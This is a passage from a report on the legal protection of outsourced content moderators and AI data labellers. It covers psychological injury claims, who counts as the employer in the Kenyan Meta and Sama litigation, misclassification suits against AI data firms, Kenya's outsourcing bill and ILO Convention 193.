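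Secrecy agreements make it harder for moderators to get support. Companies justify the agreements as protection for intellectual property, and moderators who handle users' private posts do need some duty of confidentiality. But GIZ's informants said managers in Africa interpreted the agreements as a ban on even informal conversations about distress. The agreements also discouraged workers from telling relatives or therapists enough to get help. In earlier research by Spence and colleagues, moderators who talked to co-workers were less distressed, while using mental health services made no significant difference. A broad ban on talking may therefore cut off the form of support that appears to help most. Clients could protect users' data and still exempt conversations with clinicians, lawyers and co-workers.

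Company secrecy also limits the evidence. Spence and DeMarco cannot share their data because the employer does not want them to, and they note that research on employees' mental health can expose a company to lawsuits. If clients and contractors keep such findings to themselves, neither workers nor inspectors can tell which measures have failed.

Care also needs to continue after the job ends, since symptoms can outlast the contract. In-house counselling usually stops when employment does. GIZ describes women who paid for their own therapy before they could return to work. In 2023 a Kenyan court ordered Meta and other companies to provide proper psychiatric care for moderators (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Kenya*, 2023).

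### When the law treats mental illness as a work injury

The ILO treats safe and healthy work as a fundamental principle, and its list of occupational diseases, revised in 2010, includes PTSD. The list also covers other mental disorders when a direct link to work is established. But it is part of a recommendation, which does not bind governments, and national lists can be narrower.

Spain's list of occupational diseases includes no illnesses caused by psychosocial hazards. A moderator there who develops a mental illness can have it treated as a work accident only by proving that the job was its only cause. Igartua Miró criticises this test because most mental illnesses have several causes.

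A moderator in Barcelona nevertheless met this requirement in January 2024. Born in 1997, he had joined CCC Barcelona Digital Services, a Telus company that moderated for Meta, in September 2018. The company put him in a "high priority" section, where he repeatedly watched footage of beheadings, torture and suicide and had to make immediate decisions. In May 2019 he began 21 months of sick leave with panic attacks, nightmares and an intense fear of death.

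The company argued that the job was not the sole cause of the worker's PTSD. It pointed out that he had worked there for months before falling ill, and had seen a psychologist at 16 and again in February 2019. It added that its 22 recorded accidents in 2019 were all physical, mostly from falls, knocks or strain. This last point was partly circular, because mental illness would not appear in accident records if the company did not class it as an accident. The court sided with the worker, relying on medical evidence that the job was the "sole, exclusive and unquestionable trigger" of his PTSD.

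Public institutions did much to make this outcome possible. A psychiatrist in the public health system confirmed the diagnosis, and the labour inspectorate linked the illness to the job. The company had identified psychosocial hazards in its own 2019 and 2020 risk assessments but had not offered him health monitoring. The inspectorate proposed a fine for this kind of failure. Even with that help, the social security agency took 22 months to classify the illness as work-related, and the company then challenged the decision in court.

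The ruling concerned social insurance, so the worker did not have to prove that anyone was at fault. It entitled him to extra sick-leave compensation, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. Telus said it would appeal. Meta declined to comment because it was not a party to the case.

National law, not the ILO list, determines whether a moderator in Kenya, Ghana, India or the Philippines can receive compensation for a mental illness and how much they must prove. Philippine rules, for instance, allow a claim for an unlisted illness if working conditions increased the risk of it, an easier test than Spain's. In practice, workers may struggle to bring a claim. GIZ's experts said South Asian platforms commonly class data workers as independent contractors, which excludes them from social security, and that mental health there rarely counts as an occupational concern. Even under a generous rule,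 a claim would be difficult without an inspector's report or a specialist's diagnosis.

### What moderators have received

The best-known payment came from a United States lawsuit that Facebook settled in 2020, agreeing to pay $52 million over psychological harm to moderators. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether Facebook had caused their illnesses, although Igartua Miró describes the outcome as a judgment against the company. She gives the number of recipients as 11,250, which works out to about $4,600 each before legal fees. YouTube settled a similar claim for $4.3 million.

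The Barcelona claims are for much larger sums per person. In July 2025, 344 moderators sought up to €100,000 each from Meta and its contractors for severe psychological injuries, according to Catalan News (2025). If all of them won the maximum, the total would be €34.4 million, or about $40 million at the exchange rate of the time. That is roughly three-quarters of the US settlement, for about 3 per cent as many people. The companies would pay that much only if they lost or agreed to settle.

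A newspaper investigation cited by Eurogip, a French body that follows occupational risks, found that up to a quarter of the 2,000 workers at the Barcelona site were on sick leave, mostly for mental health problems. Lourenço and Caña (2026), in *Arranca el juicio por el despido a moderadores de las redes*, reported in September that former Telus workers had made more than 1,200 claims over post-traumatic stress or severe depression, as a trial over their dismissal began. These figures come from press reports and the claims remain allegations, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that only unusually vulnerable people fall ill.

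In Kenya, campaigners were still asking for compensation in November 2026. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, had called for payments to affected data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026). The Nairobi moderators, like the man in Barcelona, had psychiatric diagnoses. He obtained recognition through a public insurance system without having to prove that Meta was responsible, whereas they had to pursue Meta and Sama in court.

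## Who counts as the employer

Meta and Sama told the Kenyan courts that Sama alone employed the Nairobi moderators. The moderators argued that Meta employed them too. The answer mattered because most labour rights are claims against an employer. These rights include the minimum wage, safe working conditions, notice of redundancy and a union's right to bargain. When Sama announced redundancies in January 2023, for example, Kenya's Employment Act required the employer to give a month's notice and to choose fairly whom to dismiss. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, argued that a court had to identify the employer before it could decide whether anyone had met these duties.

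Platform workers, such as those who work through Scale AI's Outlier, first have to show that they are employees. The moderators had employment contracts and disagreed with the companies only about who else owed them an employer's duties.

### Definitions and tests

An employee works under someone else's direction in return for wages. A self-employed worker runs a business, sells a service to customers, decides how to provide it and bears the risk of a loss. Misclassification means treating a worker as self-employed when the facts of the work make them an employee. A company that does this avoids paying overtime, payroll taxes and benefits. Joint employers are two or more companies that owe an employer's duties to the same worker, whether each owes all the duties or they divide them.

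Courts look past the label in the contract to how people do the work in practice, using some mixture of four tests:

| Test | Points towards employment | Points towards self-employment |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The company sets the hours, method and pace | The worker decides how and when to do the job |
| Integration | The work is part of the company's main business | The work is incidental, like repairing the office roof |
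| Economic dependence | The worker relies on the company for a living and cannot negotiate | The worker has other customers and sets prices |
| Tools | The company provides them | The worker brings them |

Countries weigh the tests differently. In a 2013 tax case, a Kenyan judge held that control and integration were no longer conclusive and that the paperwork and the method of payment were critical. US federal law also considers how permanent the relationship is and whether the worker can make a profit through good management, as the employment lawyer Michael Lore explains in *New Texas Lawsuit Targets AI Company for Misclassifying 1099 Workers*. (Form 1099 is the tax form that American companies give to contractors.)

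In data work, who owns the tools is a poor guide to whether a worker is an employee. Many platform workers use their own laptops, which would once have suggested independence, but the platform or the client owns the software that allocates and measures the work.

### A moderator in the client's software

Judge Byram Ongaya of Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court gave the fullest judicial analysis of an outsourced moderator's position in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (Kenya Law, 2023). On 2 June 2023 he ruled on a request to stop Sama from dismissing 260 Facebook moderators before their case came to trial.

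Ongaya began with the Employment Act, which defines an employer as anyone who has entered into a contract of service, including that employer's "agent, foreman, manager or factor". He relied on *Cable & Wireless v Muscat*, a 2006 English appeal judgment, for the essentials of an employment contract: one side must provide paid work and have control, and the other must do the work. It does not matter whether the wages pass through a third party.

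Ongaya then applied these essentials to Meta. The posts were on Meta's sites, so only Meta could provide the work. Meta controlled the work through its moderation software, SRT, which assigned posts to each moderator, set speed and accuracy targets, and recorded working time, including bathroom breaks. Sama's managers copied the performance figures from SRT onto payslips, and Ongaya found that Meta calculated and supplied each moderator's pay. Sama recruited and trained the moderators, gave them an office and managed personnel. Ongaya concluded that Meta was the "primary or principal" employer and Sama its agent, which also made Sama an employer under the Act's definition.

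Foxglove, a British campaign group that supported the moderators, announced in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) that Facebook, not Sama, was their "true employer". Its summary went further than the judge, who held both companies responsible.

Meta answered that it was not a party to the moderators' written contracts with Sama and had no role in recruitment or the redundancies. It also argued that, as a foreign company, it was outside the court's jurisdiction. DW's *Meta could face trial in Kenya for firing content moderators* (2024) reports that the Court of Appeal later rejected this argument. Sama said that its own managers supervised the moderators and that nobody was disciplined for being slow. It added that it had no direct legal relationship with Meta, because Meta had hired Sama's parent company, which then subcontracted the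 work.

None of the companies showed the judge these outsourcing contracts, and this counted heavily against them. Ongaya accepted that Meta was entitled to outsource moderation, but said it had to show how the contract divided the employer's duties. He contrasted this with a 2022 case involving Bollore Africa Logistics, in which the court saw the outsourcing agreement and held that the contractor was the sole employer.

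Some of his evidence was weaker. He relied on a job offer that did not name the employer, but the letter renewing the contract a year later described the worker as a moderator with Samasource, and a Sama director signed it. He read this as Sama signing on Meta's behalf, though it is equally natural to read it as showing that Sama was the employer.

The ruling no longer has legal force. It was an interim decision based on written statements untested by cross-examination. On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal set it aside "in its entirety", according to Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024). This also ended the order that the companies provide psychiatric care. The three appeal judges held that Ongaya had in effect written a final judgment, when he should have asked only whether the moderators had a case worth trying and needed protection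 until the trial. Mutemi argued that the finding about Meta was only an observation because it was not among the orders, but the judges said it could still prejudice the trial.

Kenya's Court of Appeal overturned the finding that Meta was the "true employer", but it did not decide who the employer was, so Meta has not won that argument either. Accounts of the case often miss this history. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, an overview by Nothias based on a March 2026 talk, still reports the finding without mentioning that it was overturned.

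On the usual tests, the moderators have a good case that Meta was at least a joint employer. Their work was essential to running Facebook, they did it in Meta's software, and their jobs depended on Meta, the only client of Sama's moderation business. The formal evidence, however, points to Sama as the employer. At trial the moderators will also have to answer the argument made by Majorel, the contractor that replaced Sama, that a court need not infer an employment contract with Meta when Sama already accepts that it was the employer.

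### A platform worker paid per task

People who label images or rate answers on a platform may have little freedom once they start a task. They can usually log in at any hour, turn down tasks and work for a competitor the same day, which looks like self-employment on paper. Scale's spokesperson told the San Francisco news site Gazetteer SF that the company offered flexible work and that feedback from workers was overwhelmingly positive.

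Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale in San Francisco in December 2024. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reports his allegation that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used an algorithm to reduce their pay. He also alleged that software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, that Scale docked pay when a task ran over its time estimate, and that it moved people to lower-paid projects without notice, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees.

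California law favours such claims. Its "ABC test" presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three of the following:

- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control, both in the contract and in practice;
- **B:** the work is outside the company's usual business;
- **C:** the worker has an established independent business of the same kind.

Scale would have struggled most with the second condition, because it sells the data that its workers produce. Even a platform that stopped monitoring its workers entirely would have that problem.

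No court applied the test to Scale. The company settled for $12.5 million while denying liability, and a judge gave preliminary approval. The fund covers people who worked for Scale, directly or through two related firms, while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Labellers in Kenya or the Philippines who did the same tasks on the same platform get nothing from it.

The payment does not seem to have changed how Scale engages people. Outlier still had more than 900,000 freelancers in October 2026, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees* reported that, in the same month, a gig staffing company settled a case brought by the city of San Francisco over delivery drivers, agreeing not only to pay $2.3 million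 but also to treat all its California workers as employees. A public authority can insist on a change in future practice, while individual workers who have already left a platform have more reason to take the money.

Federal enforcement, by contrast, has weakened. The US Department of Labor had been investigating Scale's compliance with the federal law on minimum wages and overtime since at least August 2024, but Gazetteer SF reports that it dropped the investigation as the Trump administration relaxed enforcement on contract work. That leaves workers to bring private suits. In May 2025 a worker brought similar claims against Surge AI, which supplies annotators to Meta and OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) describes the case as a proposed class action seeking the minimum wage, overtime and breaks that California guarantees to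 employees.

These suits target the data companies. McKinney sued Scale, its top executives and a staffing firm called HireArt, but none of the AI developers that bought the data. A win would have made Scale an employer without changing its clients' status as customers.

### A professional hired for a few weeks

Experts who write or rate model answers are harder to classify. They could sell their skills elsewhere, some have another job, and a project may last only days. This weakens the argument that they depend on one company, but it doesn't rule out employment, since a shop assistant hired for the Christmas rush is still an employee.

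The tests can conflict, as they do for Katya, the writer whom Mercor hired. She could refuse projects and her first one was short, which points towards self-employment, but she had to use monitoring software and had no business of her own, which points towards employment. Her next offer from Mercor arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after she signed. According to 凤凰网, she accepted because the sudden end of the first project had shaken her, and she worked until she had to sleep. She was free to decline, but a freelance writer with other customers would have found that much easier.

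A doctor who has a practice and rates medical answers at weekends may find it harder to claim employee status. The law firm Reed Smith expects the telehealth company Mochi Health, which clinicians are suing for misclassification, to argue that they set their own schedules, exercised autonomy and ran their own practices. The company may also argue that the clinicians' circumstances differ too much for a single class action. Both defences would suit a company like Mercor, which supplies expert work to AI developers. The workers' best reply would be the second condition of California's test, which requires a contractor's work to fall outside the company's usual business. That condition depends on what the company does, so differences between the workers' circumstances wouldn't matter.

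A case that might have tested this, *White v. Mercor*, began in a Texas federal court on 8 May 2026. The plaintiff alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private decision-maker rule instead of a court. Arbitration clauses often require each worker to proceed alone, which is rarely worthwhile for someone owed a few hundred dollars, and an arbitrator's decision sets no precedent for other workers.

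Mercor also faces at least seven class actions over a data breach. The claims do not depend on employment status, but the lawsuits may produce evidence about it. According to the blog Law in Action, plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored its contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. If that is true, workers could use it to show that Mercor controlled their work, and perhaps that its clients did too.

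### The European presumption

The European Union has adopted a weaker version of California's approach. Under its Platform Work Directive of October 2024, member states must presume that a platform employs a worker once the facts indicate direction and control. The worker must therefore first point to some evidence of control, whereas California's presumption applies from the start. The platform can then try to prove that the worker is self-employed.

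The European Commission originally proposed a common list of five criteria, any two of which would have triggered the presumption. The final text dropped the list and left the meaning of direction and control to national law and practice, interpreted in light of EU case law. The same Outlier worker could therefore count as an employee in one member state and as self-employed in another.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Directives do not bind private companies directly, so a worker in a country that missed the deadline cannot yet use the new presumption against a platform. For contracts that began before the deadline, the presumption applies only to the period after that date.

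Monitoring on Outlier, Scale's platform, could become an early test of the presumption of employment. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a Paris research group, found that the records could be turned into a video of the whole session. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that workers agree to them, and that no regulator has found wrongdoing. Workers' agreement may matter under privacy law, but it would do little to rebut a presumption of employment, because ordinary employees also agree to supervision when they take a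 job.

The directive covers online work and platforms based anywhere in the world, but only when the work is done in the EU, so it does not protect a labeller in Nairobi even if the platform is French. The presumption applies to the platform, not its customers, so it would not help someone like Grace, who already had an employer and whose problem was that another company set her pace.

### Should duties follow control?

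Ongaya's reasoning appeals to the principle that whoever controls the work should carry the duties. The principle has good practical grounds, because a company that controls a hazard is best placed to reduce it. Meta controlled the queue and the pace, so a safety duty on Sama alone would have changed neither. The principle also stops a client from keeping power over a job while leaving the liability with a smaller company that may be unable to pay, such as Sama, which is now in liquidation.

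Critics object that every careful buyer exercises some control. A supermarket gives its bakery a recipe, inspects the kitchen and sends back burnt loaves, and nobody thinks this makes it the bakers' employer. If checking quality made a buyer an employer, almost any company that outsourced a service would employ its contractor's workers.

The usual reply is that controlling a product differs from controlling a person. The supermarket does not know which baker made a loaf, how long he spent in the bathroom or what he should earn that month. Ongaya provisionally found that Meta knew or decided all of these things about individual moderators. This difference answers the objection in the Kenyan case.

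It is harder to tell whether a client is an employer in data work in general, because the product is a series of individual judgements. A client that wants reliable labels has to measure how often each labeller is wrong. It may also have good reasons to keep the work inside its own software, such as protecting users' private posts. Sama told the court that moderators could not have done the job in any other system. How the client uses the measurements matters more than either practice, neither of which should make it an employer. Returning a faulty batch to the contractor is quality control, but setting one worker's pace, adjusting her pay or removing her from the project is management.

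Parts of Ongaya's ruling go beyond this limit. He relied heavily on Meta being the "owner" of the digital work, but a bank that outsources its telephone helpline owns that work in much the same sense. A trial court could reach the same conclusion on the narrower ground that Meta managed individual workers, if the evidence shows that it did.

Even a narrow test would give clients a reason to rearrange their contracts. They could send targets to the contractor and let its supervisors enforce them, which would change little for the worker. They might also avoid requiring breaks or limits on exposure, in case a court treated them as signs of control. A law could prevent this by stating that safety measures are not evidence of employment.

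Some duties need not depend on employment. In his ruling, Ongaya distinguished an employer's obligations from those that Kenya's Occupational Safety and Health Act places on whoever owns the workplace, and he suggested that a digital workspace might count as a workplace. On that approach, Meta could be responsible for the safety of its moderation software while Sama remained responsible for wages and notice, and a court would not have to choose a single employer for both. The Court of Appeal set this part aside with the rest of the ruling, without deciding whether it was right.

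## Labour law where the work is done

A Nairobi moderator whose wages arrive late can complain to a local labour officer, under Kenyan law, about the contractor that signed her contract. She does not need a court to decide first whether Meta employs her. For most data workers, the host country's authorities are the nearest source of help, but they are overstretched and answer to governments that want to attract outsourcing contracts.

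### Inspectors, courts and penalties

Labour inspectors enter workplaces, question staff and check pay and time records. They can act without a complaint, which matters in an industry where many workers fear reprisals for speaking up. In Kenya, labour officers deal with pay, hours and dismissals, while safety officers deal with hazards. A safety officer can issue an improvement notice, which requires the employer to correct a fault, or a prohibition notice, which stops dangerous work until the employer has made it safe.

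Workers can also sue in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court, which can order back pay, reinstatement or up to 12 months' wages for unfair dismissal. A dismissed labeller may not have the time and money for a lawsuit, so a small claim for unpaid overtime is more likely to succeed through an inspector than in court.

There are too few inspectors to do this work well. The ILO has suggested one inspector for every 10,000 workers in industrial economies and one for every 40,000 in the least developed countries. Kenya has about 20 million workers and would need some 500 inspectors to meet even the lower standard. Ghana, with roughly 13 million, would need more than 300. The US Department of Labor, in its yearly *Findings on the Worst Forms of Child Labor*, has repeatedly judged Kenya's inspectorate too small for its workforce.

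Penalties can also be too light to deter violations. An employer that underpays its staff loses nothing if it only has to repay the missing wages when an inspector finds out. A fine deters underpayment only if it is larger than the savings and the employer expects an inspection.

### Why data work is hard to inspect

The hazards of content moderation are harder for a labour inspector to see than a blocked fire exit in a garment factory. The inspector sees people at desks, and the contractor may describe the business as a call centre. The hazards come from the content in the moderators' queue and from their productivity targets, which the client's software may control. The inspector can demand the contractor's payslips, but the detailed record of what each moderator watched, and how fast, may be on the client's servers abroad.

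Home working makes inspection harder still. Platform workers work in thousands of private homes, which inspectors in many countries cannot enter without consent or a court order. If the platform treats these workers as self-employed, the labour office may have no employer on file to inspect. Inspecting pay and task records online would suit this work better than visits, but the platform would have to hand over the records.

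Many outsourcing firms also operate in export processing zones (EPZs), which are areas or individual sites where governments offer tax breaks and lighter customs rules to companies that sell abroad. Sama's Kenyan company, for example, was called Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited. Kenyan labour law applies inside these zones, but enforcing it is politically difficult because the state has given up revenue to attract these companies and does not want inspectors to drive them away.

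Migrant workers have another reason not to complain. Moderating posts from across Africa requires speakers of many languages, so contractors in Nairobi and Accra have recruited from other countries. A foreign moderator's work permit usually depends on her job. If she complains and the contractor dismisses her, she may have to leave the country before anyone hears her claim.

### Kenya's outsourcing bill

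Kenya's Parliament is considering a bill that would change the law on who is responsible for outsourced workers. Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader, put forward the *Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024*, which also covers investment, land, housing and counterfeit goods, in November 2024. The Senate finished considering it in August 2025, according to the copy published by Mzalendo, a group that monitors Parliament.

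Members of Kenya's National Assembly debated the bill at second reading on 30 June and 4 August 2026 and passed it on 19 August (National Assembly of Kenya, 2026). Because they had amended it, it had to go back to the Senate. If the Senate accepts the amendments, the bill goes to the president for signature. Otherwise, a committee from both chambers has to negotiate a common text. The Senate's decision can take months. The Assembly returned two other bills in August 2025, and the Senate took until March 2026 to accept the changes to one and reject those to the other.

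GIZ has nevertheless described the outsourcing bill as law, probably because Parliament passed another bill with the same name and year. The president signed the other bill on 11 December 2024, as the National Assembly of Kenya's *Bills Tracker, 2026* (2026) shows. That Act amended laws on banking, standards and special economic zones, according to EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025).

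The three clauses on outsourced work (clauses 10 to 12) may differ from the 2024 text by the time the bill becomes law. On the day the Assembly passed it, members deleted one clause on investment and rewrote others (National Assembly of Kenya, *Votes and Proceedings*, 2026).

Clause 10 would change two definitions in the Employment Act. The Act now defines an employee as anyone employed for wages or a salary, including an apprentice. The bill would add "a person who performs his duties remotely or on-site" in business process outsourcing or an "information technology enabled service". The employer would still be whoever entered into a contract of service with the worker, along with that employer's agent, foreman or manager.

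Kimani Ichung'wah, the National Assembly majority leader, presented the clause as recognition for remote workers. He argued that the existing Act was written for people with an appointment letter and a physical place of work, according to Capital FM's *Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers* (2026). This overstates the problem. The Act covers spoken and implied contracts of service, so a person employed to work from home is already an employee.

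Clause 10 could matter more to platform workers. A labeller on Outlier might argue that she is an employee because she works remotely within an "IT-enabled service", a term the clause doesn't define. But Scale would be her employer only if it had a contract of service with her, which platforms deny, so the new wording could make her an employee without giving her an employer.

The bill's definition of business process outsourcing is also uncertain, because it covers the transfer of an organisation's recurring activities "and decision rights" to a contractor. Meta handed its moderation to Sama but kept control of the rules, the software and, according to the moderators, the pace of work. A lawyer could argue that Meta never transferred the decision rights, so the arrangement was not outsourcing under the bill. Sama's staff would still have been employees under the ordinary definition.

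Clause 11 contains the bill's main new duties. It would require an outsourcing firm or IT service provider that employs people to give them the tools they need, even if someone else owns those tools. The employer would also have to answer any claim an employee brings under the employment contract, and could not defend itself by arguing that another company benefited from the work.

The clause would help a worker with an ordinary wage claim against a solvent contractor, because the contractor could no longer defend against a claim for unpaid overtime by saying the client was responsible. However, the clause sets no penalty of its own, whereas another part of the same bill provides for fines of up to two million shillings for some counterfeiting offences.

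Clause 12 would bring the new definition of an employee into the Occupational Safety and Health Act and add "on site or remote location" to the Act's definition of a workplace. The second change is small, since the current definition already includes any "location" where a worker is in the course of employment. The clause does not mention psychosocial hazards. The Act counts injury to health as bodily injury, but an employer could still dispute whether that includes trauma from watching videos.

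### Whether the bill shields foreign clients

The bill, as published in 2024, gives clients no immunity, although critics describe it as protection for companies like Meta. Clause 11 makes the contractor responsible without making it solely responsible, and leaves other kinds of claim open.

| Claim | Against the contractor | Against the foreign client |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, notice or unfair dismissal | Clause 11 makes it responsible | Possible if a court finds that the client was also an employer |
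| Breach of safety law | Possible, since it is the employer | Possible if a court finds that the client also controlled the workplace |
| Negligence, meaning carelessness that injures someone | Possible | Possible, as the three clauses do not mention it |

The first row shows where the bill could help clients most. In the Kenyan lawsuit, Judge Ongaya found provisionally that Meta was the principal employer and Sama its agent. The bill's new definition of an employer keeps the word "agent", so a court could still follow that reasoning. But Meta could reply that Parliament has now considered outsourced work and chosen to make the contractor responsible for it. That argument might persuade a judge who was unsure whether to infer a second employment contract.

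The second row depends on a different part of the safety Act, which places duties on a workplace's "occupier", meaning whoever actually occupies it, whether or not they own it. The bill does not change that definition, so moderators could still argue that a client occupies the digital workplace it runs.

Making only the contractor clearly responsible does little for workers if the contractor has no money, a problem Sama's former workers may face. Parliament could fix this by making the client liable whenever the contractor fails to pay, or by stating in the bill that clause 11 does not limit claims against anyone else. The bill does not cover pending cases, so the existing lawsuit would probably continue under the law in force at the time of the events.

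Cheruiyot defended the bill as a way to bring jobs to Kenya. He told critics that the trade ministry had proposed the outsourcing clause on behalf of companies in the sector, which he said could grow from thousands of jobs to millions, Kenyans.co.ke reports. He added that the worker's contract is with the outsourcing firm and that Kenyan law governs any dispute between them. This fairly describes the written contract, but he was assuming an answer to the question the moderators took to court. He offered to tighten the drafting so that outsourcing firms would have to meet higher labour standards.

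Labour leaders want Parliament to amend all three clauses of the bill. Frida Mwangi, who chairs the Kenya Union of Gig Workers, said the bill overlooks people who work for outsourcing firms but is otherwise good (Kipruto, 2026, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*). Wycliffe Alutalala of the Africa Tech Workers Movement wants clause 10 to classify people hired online as employees. Alutalala, who has driven for Uber for 11 years, said the company pays nothing towards his health cover or pension.

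Thirty-six digital workers tried to stop the bill in court, arguing that the Senate had not consulted the public properly. In June 2026 Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed their petition as premature because a bill is not yet law. He did not decide whether the consultation was adequate, so opponents could raise the issue again if the president signs the bill.

### From Nairobi to Accra

By the time Parliament took up the bill, Meta had already moved its African content moderation once, from Sama to the Luxembourg company Majorel in 2023. Teleperformance, a large French outsourcing firm, bought Majorel later that year. In April 2025 the Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that about 150 moderators were working for Majorel in Accra, Ghana, at a site Meta had not publicly disclosed.

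The Ghanaian allegations were much like the Kenyan ones. Moderators said that videos of killings and child abuse had left them with depression, anxiety and insomnia, and that some had turned to drugs or alcohol. They said that the psychological support was inadequate and that managers had found out what they told the wellbeing staff. Base pay was about £64 a month and performance bonuses could exceed it, so moderators could not easily slow down after a disturbing video.

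Lawyers in Ghana, working with Foxglove, were preparing two cases. One concerned psychological injuries to a group of moderators. The other concerned a moderator from East Africa who said the company had dismissed him after he attempted suicide.

Teleperformance disputed the claims, saying that it employed licensed mental health professionals and that its local moderators earned nearly ten times Ghana's minimum wage, including allowances. Meta said that its contracts required counselling, round-the-clock support and pay above the industry standard in each market. The pay figures are compatible because Ghana's minimum wage is very low and Teleperformance's figure includes allowances. Outsiders have only the moderators' accounts and the companies' denials to judge the quality of care.

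Meta may have moved the work to escape Kenya's courts, where a former moderator had sued Meta and Sama in 2022, before the work left Sama. But Sama had its own reasons to stop, and Majorel already operated in several African countries. It is clearer that a lawsuit in one host country did not protect the people who did the same job in the next, because each group of workers had to start again under a different labour law.

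### Do host countries weaken protection to win contracts?

Many critics see the bill and the move as parts of a race to the bottom. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Clients can move data work between countries quickly, because it needs little more than computers, connections and people with the right languages.
2. Strict labour law raises a client's costs or legal risks.
3. Host governments want the jobs and know that clients can leave.
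4. Each government therefore has a reason to offer weaker protection than its neighbours, even if all of them would prefer higher standards.

Kenya provides good evidence for the third step. Cheruiyot described his bill as a set of changes industry had requested to make the country more attractive to investors. He published it less than two months after the Court of Appeal confirmed that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. The bill's investment clauses are further evidence. They list factors for officials to consider when deciding whether a foreign investment benefits Kenya, including jobs, skills, tax revenue and technology. Pay and safety are not listed, although officials may add other factors. The existing law has much the same list, so these priorities are long-standing rather than a new concession.

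There is also some evidence that clients leave. Remotasks dropped its Kenyan workers, and Meta's moderation moved to Ghana after the first Kenyan lawsuit. Neither case shows that labour law was the reason. To test that, a researcher would have to compare the contracts countries won before and after they changed their laws, but clients keep most of those contracts secret.

Other facts count against a simple race to the bottom. Kenya raised the minimum wage for a Nairobi labourer by 12 per cent in May 2026 while it was trying to attract outsourcing firms. Clause 11 would also give contractors another duty and remove one of their defences, which is unlikely to attract them, though it may suit their clients. Labour costs are only one part of a client's choice. Cheruiyot himself named fluent English and young, technically skilled workers as reasons to come to Kenya, and a country cannot gain those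 by weakening its safety law. Clients that need moderation in Amharic or Somali have even fewer countries to choose from.

Kenya's government is competing for outsourcing work and has let the industry help shape its labour law, but nobody has shown that weaker protection for workers wins contracts. If it does, the advantage may not last, because Ghana or Uganda could weaken their protections too. A standard that applied in every host country would remove the incentive to do so, and in 2026 the ILO adopted one for part of the industry.

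### ILO Convention 193

The International Labour Conference adopted the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention (C193) on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Namibia, Indonesia and Spain were among the countries in favour. The United States, where most of the largest buyers of data work are based, voted against, and the United Kingdom and Bangladesh abstained.

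C193 covers platform work in person, such as taxi driving, and online, including data labelling and content moderation. It applies whether the worker is an employee or self-employed. Some of its protections depend on that status and others do not:

| Subject | Employees | Self-employed workers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | At least the applicable minimum wage, not counting tips, and work expenses in line with national law | Governments should consider whether a minimum should apply |
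| Safety and health | Right to a safe and healthy working environment | The same right |
| Unions | Freedom of association and collective bargaining | The same rights |
| Social security | Terms no worse than other employees have | Terms no worse than other self-employed people have |

The pay rules would only partly close the largest gap in data work, because a labeller whom national law classes as self-employed would still have no guaranteed minimum pay, however many unpaid hours she spent on tests and waiting for tasks. Platforms would have to pay on time and give clear information about pay and deductions, which would at least help workers compare the quoted rate with what they receive.

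C193 requires governments to make sure that platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how people do the work and how they are paid. Eurofound (2026), the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, notes that C193 neither prescribes employment status nor bans self-employment. It therefore requires less than the EU directive, which presumes employment once there is evidence of control. A country whose courts give great weight to the written contract would have to examine the facts more closely, but it could keep its own tests.

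The Convention's safety protections apply whether or not a worker is classified as an employee. The ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026) describes this as an extension of rights that earlier conventions had limited to employees. A self-employed moderator on Appen would have the same claim to safe work as a salaried one. National law would still have to specify what that means for someone who watches violent videos at home, for example by limiting daily exposure.

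Few labour laws cover automated management, but under C193 platforms must tell workers about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them or help make decisions about their work. If such a system significantly harms a worker, for instance by refusing payment or closing her account, she can request a written explanation and a review with appropriate human involvement. This right could be the most useful part of C193 for a labeller who loses a day's pay to an unexplained rejection. It may not help if a person at the client rejected the work, because it applies to automated decisions.

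C193 also requires governments to define how platforms and intermediaries share responsibility, and to cooperate on compliance when platforms operate across borders. If a worker signs up with Clickworker and ends up labelling data in Microsoft's crowdwork system, for example, her government would have to decide which duties each company owes her. If neither company had an office or assets in the country, the government would also need help from abroad to enforce that decision, because C193 does not give labour inspectors any power outside their own country.

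Governments will have to work out much of this without detailed guidance. Negotiators had planned a non-binding recommendation to accompany C193, but ran out of time. Employers' representatives and some governments had argued for more flexible rules, while workers' representatives and most governments wanted stronger ones.

### How the convention becomes binding

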